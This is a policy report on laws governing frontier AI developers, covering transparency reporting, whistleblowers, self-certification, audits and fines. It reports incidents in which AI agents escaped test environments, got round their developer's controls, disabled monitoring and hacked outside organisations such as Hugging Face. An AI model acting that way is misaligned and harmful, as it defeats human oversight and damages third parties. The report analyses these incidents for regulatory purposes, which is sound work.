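|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how the developer "handles" them |
| Who receives confidential reports | The Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
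| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or another schedule that the office accepts |
| Whistleblower rules | A separate chapter of the labour code | None in the act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Annual public report on incidents | From 2027 | From 2028 |

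California's fine applies only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers have duties under the law but don't face this fine for ignoring them. Only the attorney general can sue to impose it. For a large developer, $1 million is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue, which is unlikely to decide whether it delays an important model. Several violations would cost more, though, and a public lawsuit might do more harm than the fine.

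### Who can blow the whistle

An employee may know about a bad test result that is missing from the published report. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with power to act. If a dismissed employee shows that reporting the problem contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform their officers and directors every quarter.

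These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group. A software engineer in another department who found a falsified test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. The new rules would not protect an employee who went to a newspaper instead of an official.

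### Checking OpenAI's account of Astra

OpenAI released a system card with Astra and published a longer account of its hacking tests. The table compares what became public about the model with what SB 53 requires a large developer to report.

| Required content | What a reader can check | What a reader has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | Almost everything, mostly by using the product | Very little |
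| Assessments of catastrophic risk | Whether the tests suit the "Critical" level in OpenAI's framework | That OpenAI disclosed every relevant test and made a serious effort to bring out the model's abilities |
| Results | Whether outside testers found something similar | The raw records and the exact set-up |
| Outside evaluators | Irregular's own report on the model | Whether other evaluators took part, and what limits OpenAI placed on them |
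| Other steps under the framework | That OpenAI at first restricted the most advanced hacking functions | That the new safeguards reduced the risk enough to justify release |

The basic facts are the easiest to check and the least important. OpenAI disclosed useful details about its assessments, including its doubts about ExploitBench and a description of the tasks it built instead. A competitor could build a similar test from other newly public browser flaws and see whether its own model performed as well. A vague summary, such as a statement that the company had tested the model for hacking, might have satisfied the statute without telling readers anything useful.

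The results are harder to check. Ordinary customers can't repeat a hacking test properly, because the safeguards interfere and OpenAI restricted the relevant functions. Irregular and UK AISI could run their own tests because they had special access. Even an honestly reported figure can be wrong. OpenAI later corrected an error in Astra's health scores that readers could hardly have found from the percentages alone.

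OpenAI's conclusion that Astra had reached the "Critical" level is fairly easy to believe because that conclusion delayed the release, though it also advertised the model's capabilities. The conclusion that the safeguards were good enough deserves more suspicion because it allowed OpenAI to start selling the model. Readers had the least independent evidence for the second conclusion, although it mattered most to anyone whose computers the model might attack.

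### The first year under SB 53

Companies published safety frameworks and test results voluntarily before these laws, but both legislatures found that some developers' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. California's first official figures on incidents aren't due until 2027, so the public can't yet tell how many reports developers have filed.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about six months after SB 53 took effect. The state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below the $1 billion in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The agents' conduct arguably fell under the fourth kind of incident, because they found ways around OpenAI's controls during an exercise meant to test hacking, not deception. But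 the state would also have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI to do so, and that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

OpenAI also did not have to publish a transparency report on the model behind most of the agents, because it had not released that model. Any assessment of the model's internal use would have gone to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence.

Winshell (2025) criticised the high incident threshold in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, ten months before the attack became public. Wiener said afterwards that Newsom should have signed the earlier, broader bill. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. OpenAI wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI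 calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

New York's 72-hour deadline wouldn't have solved this problem, because the RAISE Act uses the same four kinds of incident. A legislature that wants to hear about such attacks has to lower the threshold, for instance by requiring a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's computers. That would produce many more reports. Ziosi and colleagues say California has to decide early how to sort the serious ones from the rest.

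### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated the attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena for information at the end of September. His office said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was also monitoring other AI companies' compliance with state law.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how securely it tested its models. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. If that is right, a stricter reporting deadline would have made little difference at first, because OpenAI could not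 have reported an attack it didn't know about.

According to the complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The attorney general's office also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas mainly with material that was already public and a few dozen redacted messages.

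OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out one company for a problem that every major laboratory had identified. He also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta used some of OpenAI's publications against it, including a report that its internal agents had been able to disable monitoring. Disclosure helped the state build its case, but it may also lead other developers to conclude that publishing less is safer.

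The title page of the complaint cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Those laws let the state seek more than a fine, and Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, court orders to change how OpenAI works, and the profits from the alleged violations.

Four advocacy groups filed a separate case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX that month, also under the unfair-competition law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites news reports of incidents involving several outside organisations, including an Australian government health database and the Philadelphia police. The groups couldn't seek SB 53's penalties because only the attorney general can. No court has ruled on the allegations in either case.

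### Flattering results

A developer that chooses its own tests could run ten and summarise the three that went well. SB 53 makes this harder by requiring the developer to commit beforehand to a framework that describes how it will assess danger. Its transparency report must then summarise the assessments it made under that framework, so a reader can compare the two documents and ask about anything missing. If the developer has left out a bad result, the summary may be misleading and therefore illegal, and an employee on the safety team can report it to the attorney general.

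This works only if the framework is specific. A promise to assess hacking by "a range of methods" would give a reader nothing to compare. New York's requirement for detail should help, and its Department of Financial Services can write further rules. California could get much the same benefit by making developers list every test they ran on the finished model, including inconclusive ones, with the number of attempts.

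However, a list of tests wouldn't show whether the developer's staff had put enough effort into them. If staff gave the model poor tools or too little time in a hacking test, the report could truthfully say that the model failed to break in, even if it was more dangerous than the result suggested. Someone would have to rerun the test with better tools to find that out. Disclosure makes it easier to decide which tests to rerun, but whoever reruns them still needs access to the model.

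### Who reads the reports

California's Office of Emergency Services coordinates the response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers. Both agencies may lack staff who can judge the quality of a cyber range.

This matters less for published reports than under supervised developer testing. A competitor's engineers can read a system card and have the knowledge and motive to find fault with it. University researchers and journalists can also scrutinize it. The regulator then has to understand their criticism, which is easier than finding the mistake on its own.

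Officials are the only outside readers of the confidential incident reports and internal-use summaries, and the Hugging Face attack suggests that some of the worst dangers arise inside a company before it releases a model. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the federal government, so CAISI could in principle help to interpret them. The state can also hire experts, as it did with one of the Carnegie report's writers. But if an internal-use summary is too vague, SB 53 doesn't expressly let the Office of Emergency Services demand the test data. New York's regulator is better placed because, according to MultiState, it can add reporting duties by regulation.

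### Dangerous details and trade secrets

Both laws let developers redact what they must to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. For example, a complete account of how Astra broke into a hardened browser would help criminals, and one of how OpenAI tested Astra might help competitors. The developer has to describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

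Companies have fought other disclosure laws on these grounds. In December 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block another California law, which requires developers to disclose what data they train on. xAI called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and argued that its datasets were valuable because they weren't public. SB 53 is less open to this complaint because it requires summaries of safety tests rather than the contents of datasets, and it explicitly exempts trade secrets.

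The exception lets the developer decide what counts as a secret. A company could remove an embarrassing result and describe it as sensitive security information. Nobody has to approve the redaction, and the full version stays in the company's files until an investigator asks for it. Bonta's complaint about OpenAI's answers to the subpoenas suggests that a request may not be enough to obtain it. California could instead require developers to give officials a full version alongside the public one, as Thurnherr and colleagues suggest, under the confidentiality rules that already protect incident reports. Officials could then compare the two without opening an investigation.

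## The developer certifies itself and keeps the evidence private

Under self-certification, a developer tests its model however it likes, declares the model safe or compliant, and keeps the results private. Companies and trade groups defended something close to this in comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that was studying how to hold AI companies accountable. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) summarises those comments.

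Several of them objected that nobody yet knew how to audit AI well. TechNet, which represents technology companies, thought it was too early to require outside audits. The HR Policy Association, a group of personnel executives, wrote that no mature, accepted standards existed for measuring bias in AI systems. If a law requires audits before good methods exist, auditors will have to use poor ones, and customers may trust the resulting certificates more than they should. But a developer that certifies its own model has to rely on the same immature methods, and nobody outside the company can see how well it applied them.

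Cost was another objection. The US Chamber of Commerce put the price of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars". A start-up could hire several engineers with that money, while a company with annual revenue of $500 million would spend 0.1% of it on a $500,000 audit. Requiring every company to be audited could therefore protect the biggest companies from small competitors. NTIA accepted that audits would burden smaller businesses but thought the government could keep the cost down, for example by letting auditors ask specific questions instead of collecting all the underlying data. The objection is weak for frontier developers, because the American laws and bills on frontier AI impose their heaviest duties only on companies with large revenues.

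The Developers Alliance, another trade group, wanted accountability measures to be voluntary and risk to be "self-assessed". The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, also asked the government to let industry assess itself. OpenAI argued at the time that voluntary commitments should be enough for some matters, including testing before release. Its June 2026 blueprint instead proposed a mandatory evaluation by CAISI.

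Some critics still say that governments ask too much of AI companies. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU's AI Act overregulates and demands too much of "high-risk" systems, and calls the EU's changes to it this year "more cosmetic than real". The objection is mainly to the requirements, because the Act already lets most developers of these systems check their own compliance.

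Supporters of self-certification also say that the market and the courts already punish unsafe products. OpenAI's experience after its agents attacked Hugging Face partly supports this. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and within weeks it said it would slow the development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). No regulator had ordered this. But OpenAI learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had missed it too, there might have been no scandal to damage OpenAI's reputation.

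Large customers can also insist on seeing evidence before they buy, which ordinary chatbot subscribers don't have the bargaining power to do. Japan's government requires companies that sell it generative AI to complete check sheets on testing, and checks again after a major model update. In the United Arab Emirates, central bank guidance calls for banks to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. Schwab and colleagues describe both as rules that apply only to certain buyers and their suppliers.

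### A signed file, a bare declaration or nothing at all

How private the evidence stays depends on the form of self-certification. A developer may have to sign a declaration and keep a file of evidence that a regulator can demand. It may have to make only the declaration, with no supporting file. Or it may be free to release its product without declaring anything, as soon as its own managers are satisfied. For instance, California's SB 53 does not require a developer whose models fall below its computing threshold to say anything about the models' safety.

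The EU's AI Act requires a signed declaration and a file for most high-risk AI systems, including those used in critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. Article 43 of the Act requires the companies that provide these systems to follow a procedure called "internal control", which doesn't involve a notified body (an officially approved outside assessor). Biometric systems may need such an assessor, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices follows the rules for those products.

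Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. According to Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, which reproduces the legal text, the company has to make three checks:

- that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements
- that its technical documentation shows that the software meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems
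- that the way it designed the software, and its plan for monitoring the software after sale, match that documentation

The company then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the EU's CE mark on its product and keeps the documentation for ten years. Standard Intelligence's *Conformity assessment* points out that national authorities can demand the full file, evaluate the system themselves and order corrections. The company's employees therefore have a reason to do the work properly, because an outsider may one day read it. But nobody outside the company has to read the file before the software starts rejecting applicants, and an authority may not ask for it unless somebody complains.

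The procedure would work better if companies knew what counted as good enough. European standards bodies were supposed to write detailed technical standards by April 2025, but missed that deadline and another in August 2025. As of October 2026 they had published one, on quality management systems, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The employer's software supplier has an agreed way to make the first check but must largely decide for itself how much accuracy or human oversight is enough for the second.

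The missing standards are one reason the EU postponed these rules. The rules for the uses listed above were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but will now apply from December 2, 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products will apply from August 2, 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirmed in July that the amendments delaying the rules were in force. Because the rules don't apply yet, there is no record of how honestly companies fill in these files or how often authorities open them.

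The Act doesn't classify a frontier model as a high-risk system merely because it is powerful. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, under which developers of models with "systemic risk" must test them by attacking them. The European Commission's AI Office can enforce this duty, but Schwab and colleagues point out that even these developers don't have to involve an outside tester.

### Self-assessment in twenty jurisdictions

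Self-assessment is the most common arrangement outside the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI. In their August 2026 survey of twenty other jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating and verifying AI. Ninety of them, about two-thirds, provide for self-assessment. Thirty allow for an independent third party, and some provisions offer a choice between the two.

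Only six of the 136 provisions are binding law, and only two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, require developers to have their models evaluated. The other 130 are guidance, strategies and bills that haven't passed. Companies may still treat guidance as binding. A Japanese expert told the survey's researchers that companies in Japan understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

Not all of the ninety provisions amount to self-certification, because a company that assesses itself may still have to publish the result. The survey's figures for a related group of provisions, on assessing the risks of AI, better indicate how much stays private. Fewer than a quarter of these require anyone to send the assessment to a named authority, and 65% do not.

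Most of the testing provisions also name a kind of test without setting a pass mark. The company being assessed often chooses the pass mark as well as the test. Governments may have settled on self-assessment because it costs them very little, so its popularity isn't good evidence that it works.

### How American carmakers certify their own cars

The best-known example of self-certification for a dangerous product is American car safety. Under a 1966 law, the federal government writes safety standards, such as how well a car must protect a dummy in a crash at a given speed. The carmaker decides whether its car meets them, attaches a label saying that it does, and can then sell the car without anyone's permission. Exhaust emissions do require government approval, which is why the EPA could threaten to withhold it from Volkswagen.

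The carmaker doesn't have to run the government's exact tests, but it must not certify a car if reasonable care would have shown that the car didn't comply. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys some new cars from dealers and has laboratories test them. If one fails, the agency can investigate, order a recall and seek fines. It tests only a sample of models each year, so it relies heavily on carmakers wanting to avoid the expense and embarrassment of a recall.

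Self-certification of cars benefits from conditions that frontier AI lacks. The label on a car refers to a published standard with a definite pass mark, whereas a developer's claim that its model is safe is closer to an opinion. A laboratory that repeats a manufacturer's crash test should get much the same result. Buyers also drive the same car they saw in the showroom, whereas a developer can change an AI model overnight.

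The nearest equivalent for AI is undercover testing through a customer account. This wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI hadn't released the model behind most of the agents. An AI model can do serious damage before it goes on sale, whereas a carmaker's prototype rarely injures anyone outside the test track.

### Why a company might publish good results anyway

Under self-certification, a developer may keep its evidence private or publish it. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why sellers might disclose the quality of their products even if no law required it. A seller with good news wants buyers to know it. Buyers understand this, so when a seller says nothing, they assume the news is bad.

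Suppose five companies sell AI models that are alike except in safety. A buyer who knew how safe each model was would pay $90 for the safest, then $70, $50, $30 and $10 for the others. If all five companies keep their test results private, buyers can't tell the models apart and pay the average, $50. The companies with the $90 and $70 models could each charge more by publishing their results.

Buyers then know that the three silent companies have models worth $50, $30 and $10, so they will pay only the new average of $30. That gives the company with the $50 model a reason to publish. The average for the remaining two falls to $20, so the company with the $30 model publishes as well. Only the company with the $10 model stays silent, so buyers can infer what its model is worth. A defender of self-certification could conclude that a disclosure law is unnecessary, because market pressure will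 lead companies to publish their evidence anyway.

The result changes if publishing costs money, say $25 for each model sold. The two best companies still publish, since they keep $65 and $45. But the company with the $50 model would keep only $25 by publishing, and can get $30 by staying silent. The process stops there, and the worst model sells for $30, three times what it is worth.

The result also changes if disclosure is free but buyers infer nothing from a company's silence. They keep paying $50 for any model they know nothing about, so the two worst companies have good reason to stay silent.

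| What the model is worth to an informed buyer | Earnings if disclosure is free and buyers are suspicious | Earnings if disclosure costs $25 | Earnings if buyers ignore silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | $90, published | $65, published | $90, published |
| $70 | $70, published | $45, published | $70, published |
| $50 | $50, published | $30, silent | $50, either way |
| $30 | $30, published | $30, silent | $50, silent |
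| $10 | $10, either way | $30, silent | $50, silent |

Both problems affect AI. Disclosure has drawbacks because a detailed report can help criminals, competitors and plaintiffs. Few buyers can judge how thorough a test was, and many probably don't notice when a company has published nothing.

The argument also assumes that companies can withhold their results but can't lie about them. If a company with a model worth $10 can publish results suggesting it is worth $90, buyers will stop believing anyone's results, and a company with a good model will gain nothing by being honest. Somebody therefore has to be able to check the claims or punish false ones.

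Even perfectly informed buyers would protect only themselves. Hugging Face had not bought the model that attacked it, and somebody else's AI can hack a hospital. A safeguard might cost the developer $20 per customer, be worth $5 to that customer and prevent $50 of expected damage to strangers. The developer would lose $15 by adding it, although society would gain $35. Some customers might pay extra for a model that is better at hacking.

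*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) found a similar gap in companies' internal audits of their algorithms. Companies that make policing software naturally consider what police departments want, but the people the police watch may want something quite different. Internal auditors can also be drawn to problems that are easy to measure. The paper also describes how Google and Facebook blocked or suppressed critical findings by their own employees, so a company may not act on problems that its own staff have found.

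The evidence on voluntary disclosure is mixed. OpenAI published a long account of Astra's tests, but SemiAnalysis found that leading Chinese companies seldom published any safety results. The government's review of many of these products may have reassured Chinese customers, but customers didn't treat missing results as proof of danger often enough to make most companies publish them.

### The gas-powered alarm clock

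An investigation of Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, shows what can happen when nobody checks a company's claims. In 2009, manufacturers of most products qualified for the label by reporting their own efficiency figures. That year, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) invented four companies, gave them websites and rented mailboxes, and sought the label for 20 products that didn't exist.

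GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that the programme approved 15 of the 20 products, rejected two and hadn't answered on the other three when the investigation ended. One approved product was a petrol-powered alarm clock about the size of a small generator. Officials told GAO that probably nobody had read its description, because an automated system had found the energy figures plausible. The programme also approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes, and an "air cleaner" whose photograph showed a space heater with a feather duster attached.

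Officials questioned a dehumidifier that was supposedly 20% more efficient than any rival. They asked the fake manufacturer whether the figure was right, and approved the product when it confirmed this by email. Real companies contacted two of the fake firms about buying from them, so buyers were relying on the label.

Only four of the 20 products needed confirmation from an independent third party, and this requirement helped only when someone contacted the third party. The programme rejected a ventilating fan after the named testing organisation said it had never tested the fan, and a light bulb because it lacked certification from a designated laboratory. The air cleaner also needed to meet an outside laboratory's safety standard, but officials took the company's word that it did. The programme never gave an answer on the fourth product, a string of decorative lights.

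GAO didn't examine the checks made after products went on sale, when competitors sometimes exposed false claims. LG had to settle with the Energy Department over how it tested certain refrigerators after its rivals complained. Officials also hoped the threat of prosecution would discourage lying, but the warning on their forms cited the wrong part of federal law.

The Environmental Protection Agency and the Energy Department had already agreed in September 2009 to require tests in accredited laboratories. The covert test, published the following March, drew a lot of attention to the weaknesses they were trying to fix. From January 1, 2011, manufacturers needed third-party certification for their products. By May the agency had received about 10,000 submissions under the new procedure, according to GAO's *Energy Star* (2011). Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Third-party verification required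 for Energy Star products* explains that manufacturers could still use their own laboratories if outsiders witnessed or supervised the tests.

After the change, some manufacturers told GAO that they might take part less because certification had become expensive. Opponents of AI audits predict the same for small developers. Other manufacturers complained that the label had become a form of regulation without the usual right to an independent review, since many shops and customers wouldn't buy a product without it.

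A frontier developer couldn't get away with a fabrication as crude as the fictitious alarm clock, because thousands of people would use its model on the first day. But claims about AI safety are much harder to check than the Energy Star claims were. Officials approved a computer monitor that didn't exist, even though anyone can test a real monitor by plugging it into a meter.

### Whether lawsuits can do the rest

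If nobody checks a developer's claims in advance, the threat of being sued afterwards has to provide much of the incentive to test safely. California's case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack is the most important test so far of whether that threat is enough. The California Attorney General's Office argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If the court agrees, other developers will have a strong reason to secure their tests, even where no regulator has told them how.

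OpenAI was already facing lawsuits from at least eight states over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users, Boone reports. So the company can't assume courts will leave it alone. But those cases, like California's, began after the alleged harm. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days in July, and California didn't sue until November.

Private evidence makes these cases harder to bring. Even California's investigators, who can issue subpoenas, complain that OpenAI has withheld details of its accidents. If an AI agent damaged a small business's systems, the business would have no subpoena power before filing a lawsuit and might never find out which company made the model.

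Courts also need some idea of what a careful developer would have done. People who oppose mandatory tests because the methods are immature face the same problem here, since a judge would have to decide whether a company had tested its model properly with no agreed method for comparison. Judges can hear expert witnesses and develop a standard case by case, as they have for other new technologies, but that takes years, and in the meantime developers don't know what standard they will have to meet.

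Compensation is most useful when the damage is limited. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or data, according to the platform's statement quoted by Xinhua. OpenAI could easily afford to pay for harm on that scale. If an AI model helped cause a disaster that cost more than its developer was worth, the victims couldn't recover the full amount, and the developer would have had little financial reason to guard against losses beyond what it could pay.

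The form of self-certification affects how well lawsuits work. Much of California's complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its safeguards, which the state can do because OpenAI had described them publicly. A company that promised nothing would mainly face the other part of the case, which treats dangerous testing as a public nuisance. A law that required a signed declaration would give the courts a specific promise to enforce. If it also required a file like the EU's, investigators would know which documents to ask for, and a company that couldn't produce them would have to explain why.

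## Arrangements that combine the options

Self-certification is easier to defend if somebody occasionally re-tests the products, and limiting government testing to the most dangerous abilities makes it more affordable. Lawmakers can therefore mix the options by assigning different tests to different bodies, putting several checks on the same model, changing the arrangement as the field matures, or setting up one institution that industry pays for and government oversees.

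### Dividing the tests by risk

A public body with limited staff could run the tests itself where a mistake would be worst and leave the rest to private firms. To work out how to divide the tests, Stein and colleagues looked at who audits what in nine existing regimes. Eight are American and cover airliners, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

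In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in writing the rules, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials check the auditors. Stein and colleagues explain the difference mainly by how critical the audit is. They call an audit critical if the product could badly hurt outsiders, if nobody can estimate the risk well, if checking the company's claims is expensive, or if the audit turns up information that would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

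They turn this into three steps for a policymaker:

1. Decide whether the audit is critical. If it is, a public body should do it, or specialists whom the public body appoints. The company should choose its own auditor only if the risks are well understood and the test is standardised.
2. Ask who has the staff, skill and access to do the audit efficiently, or could build them. A large number of audits favours private firms, as long as the auditors don't need sensitive information.
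3. Give the audit to the kind of auditor whose strengths match the answers.

For AI, the steps lead to dividing the tests between public and private testers. This table gives examples of that division for a model like GPT-6 Astra.

| Type of check | Example | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of critical dangers that need deep access to the model | Attacking a hardened browser with the model's safeguards removed | A public body or experts it appoints, working with senior staff from the developer |
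| Standard benchmarks that need only ordinary queries | A fixed set of questions about computer security | Private evaluators under public oversight |
| Governance audits | Whether the developer manages risk as its policies require | Private auditors under public oversight |
| Security audits | Whether a thief could copy the model's weights | Mostly private auditors, except where the findings could help an attacker |

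Public oversight here means accrediting the private firms, setting quality standards for them and punishing those that fall short. Stein and colleagues think governments can afford to do the critical tests themselves because so few companies can pay to train a frontier model.

Their method has serious limits, most of which they acknowledge. They recorded who audits each industry but not whether the audits work, and they assumed that a regime is likely to work if its auditors suit the industry's risks. Aviation is one of their closest parallels for dangerous AI, but under its regime Boeing's employees approved parts of the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. A country that copied the regime could copy that weakness too.

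The scores behind the comparison are rough. Stein and colleagues rated each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on up to seven factors and averaged the ratings. They used the number of Google News results to measure public concern, and salaries to measure how rare the auditors' skills were. Cybersecurity at nuclear plants scored highest, at 2.66, and radio devices and company accounts lowest, at 1.43. AI could score anywhere from 1.7, slightly less critical than a defence contractor's cybersecurity, to 2.86, more critical than a nuclear plant's. The case for public testing therefore depends on judging AI to be near the top of that range, and the ratings of the nine industries can't show whether it is.

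Someone also has to classify the tests before they are run. The exercises that ended with OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face were a scored set of hacking tasks, which an official could easily have classed as a routine benchmark. A sensible rule would let the public body take over a test whenever early results look worse than expected.

### Several checks on the same model

The EU's AI Act requires several layers of checks for each of the most capable models. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk", and so falls under the stricter rules, if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. Developers do the first round of checks. They must test their models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

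The Act itself doesn't require outside evaluators, but developers can sign a code of practice from July 2025 to show that they comply with the Act, and its safety chapter does call for them. A developer that signs that chapter agrees to have qualified, independent evaluators test its model, in addition to the testing by its own staff. It can skip the outside testing for a particular risk if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't appoint one.

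The exception for a failed search is understandable, because there are few good evaluators and a strict rule could block a harmless model. But expertise is scarcest for the newest dangers, so the outside check is most likely to be missing where it would be most useful. The developer also chooses the evaluator, which gives the evaluator the same reason to be lenient that a verifier has under the FRONTIER Act.

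The Commission can then enforce the rules, a power it has had since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself if the documents don't show whether the developer is complying or if it suspects a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model and appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. A panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office to a danger, and Stan reports that Europe appointed 60 such experts in June.

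How much the extra layers help depends on whether they miss the same faults. Suppose each of three checks would catch half of all serious faults. If the checks are independent, one fault in eight gets past all three. If all three miss the same faults, half get through, and the second and third checks add expense without catching anything more. The Commission would learn little from rerunning a developer's tests with the developer's tools, as the EPA did when it repeated Volkswagen's own test, so it would do better to write different tests.

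### The EU's first cases

The Commission's first chance to use these powers came from accidents during testing rather than from a dangerous product. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on October 14 that the EU was investigating both companies.

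In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about the breaches, including whether they had hit any organisation based in the EU. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. In these cases, officials have so far relied on the companies' answers and not on the power to test a model.

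The Act may not cover the accidents. It exempts research, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about how far it reaches. The exemption covers testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI had not released the model behind most of its agents. But the exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", and an agent that escapes from a laboratory exercise and attacks a real company doesn't clearly count as either kind of testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

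OpenAI may also have an argument about timing, because the duties on developers have applied since August 2025 but the Commission couldn't enforce them until a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. If the Commission loses on either point, the EU will have three layers of checking for models on sale and much less for models that developers are still testing, which have caused the worst known accidents.

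### How large a fine random re-tests would need

A regulator that can't test every model could let developers certify their own and itself re-test a few at random, as the US government does with cars. Developers would then behave well only if they expected to lose more by cheating than they would gain. The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning in a 1968 paper on crime.

Suppose a company knows that its model would fail a safety test but could gain an amount *G* by certifying it anyway, for instance by launching before a competitor. The regulator re-tests the model with probability *p*. If it does, the re-test exposes the fault with probability *d*. A company that gets caught pays a penalty *F*. On average, cheating therefore costs the company *p* × *d* × *F*, and the penalty deters a company that cares only about money if

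*p* × *d* × *F* > *G*

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose the false certificate is worth $200 million, the chance of a re-test is 20%, and a re-test has a 50% chance of finding the fault. The company has a 10% chance of getting caught (0.2 × 0.5). With a $1 billion fine, cheating earns the company $200 million and costs it $100 million on average, so it cheats. Honesty pays better only if the fine exceeds $2 billion.

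Existing and proposed laws mostly come nowhere near that. This table applies the same 10% chance to their maximum fines.

| Law | Maximum fine | Average cost to a cheat | What it would take to reach $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $100,000 | 2,000 violations |
| New York's amended RAISE Act | $3 million for a repeat violation | $300,000 | About 667 repeat violations |
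| The FRONTIER Act, if Congress passes it | $1 million a day, for example for refusing access | $100,000 for each day | Almost five and a half years of daily fines |
| The EU's AI Act | 3% of yearly worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher | $60 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion | Yearly revenue of about $67 billion |

Only the EU's fine grows with the size of the company, and even that would be far too small for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The American laws weren't designed to support random re-tests, so this doesn't show that they fail at their own purpose. But a legislature couldn't simply add re-tests to SB 53 and rely on the existing fines.

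Fines that are too low can become an ordinary business expense. The American brokerage industry regulates itself through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which it funds. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Brad Bennett, a former FINRA enforcement chief, believes some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply with the rules.

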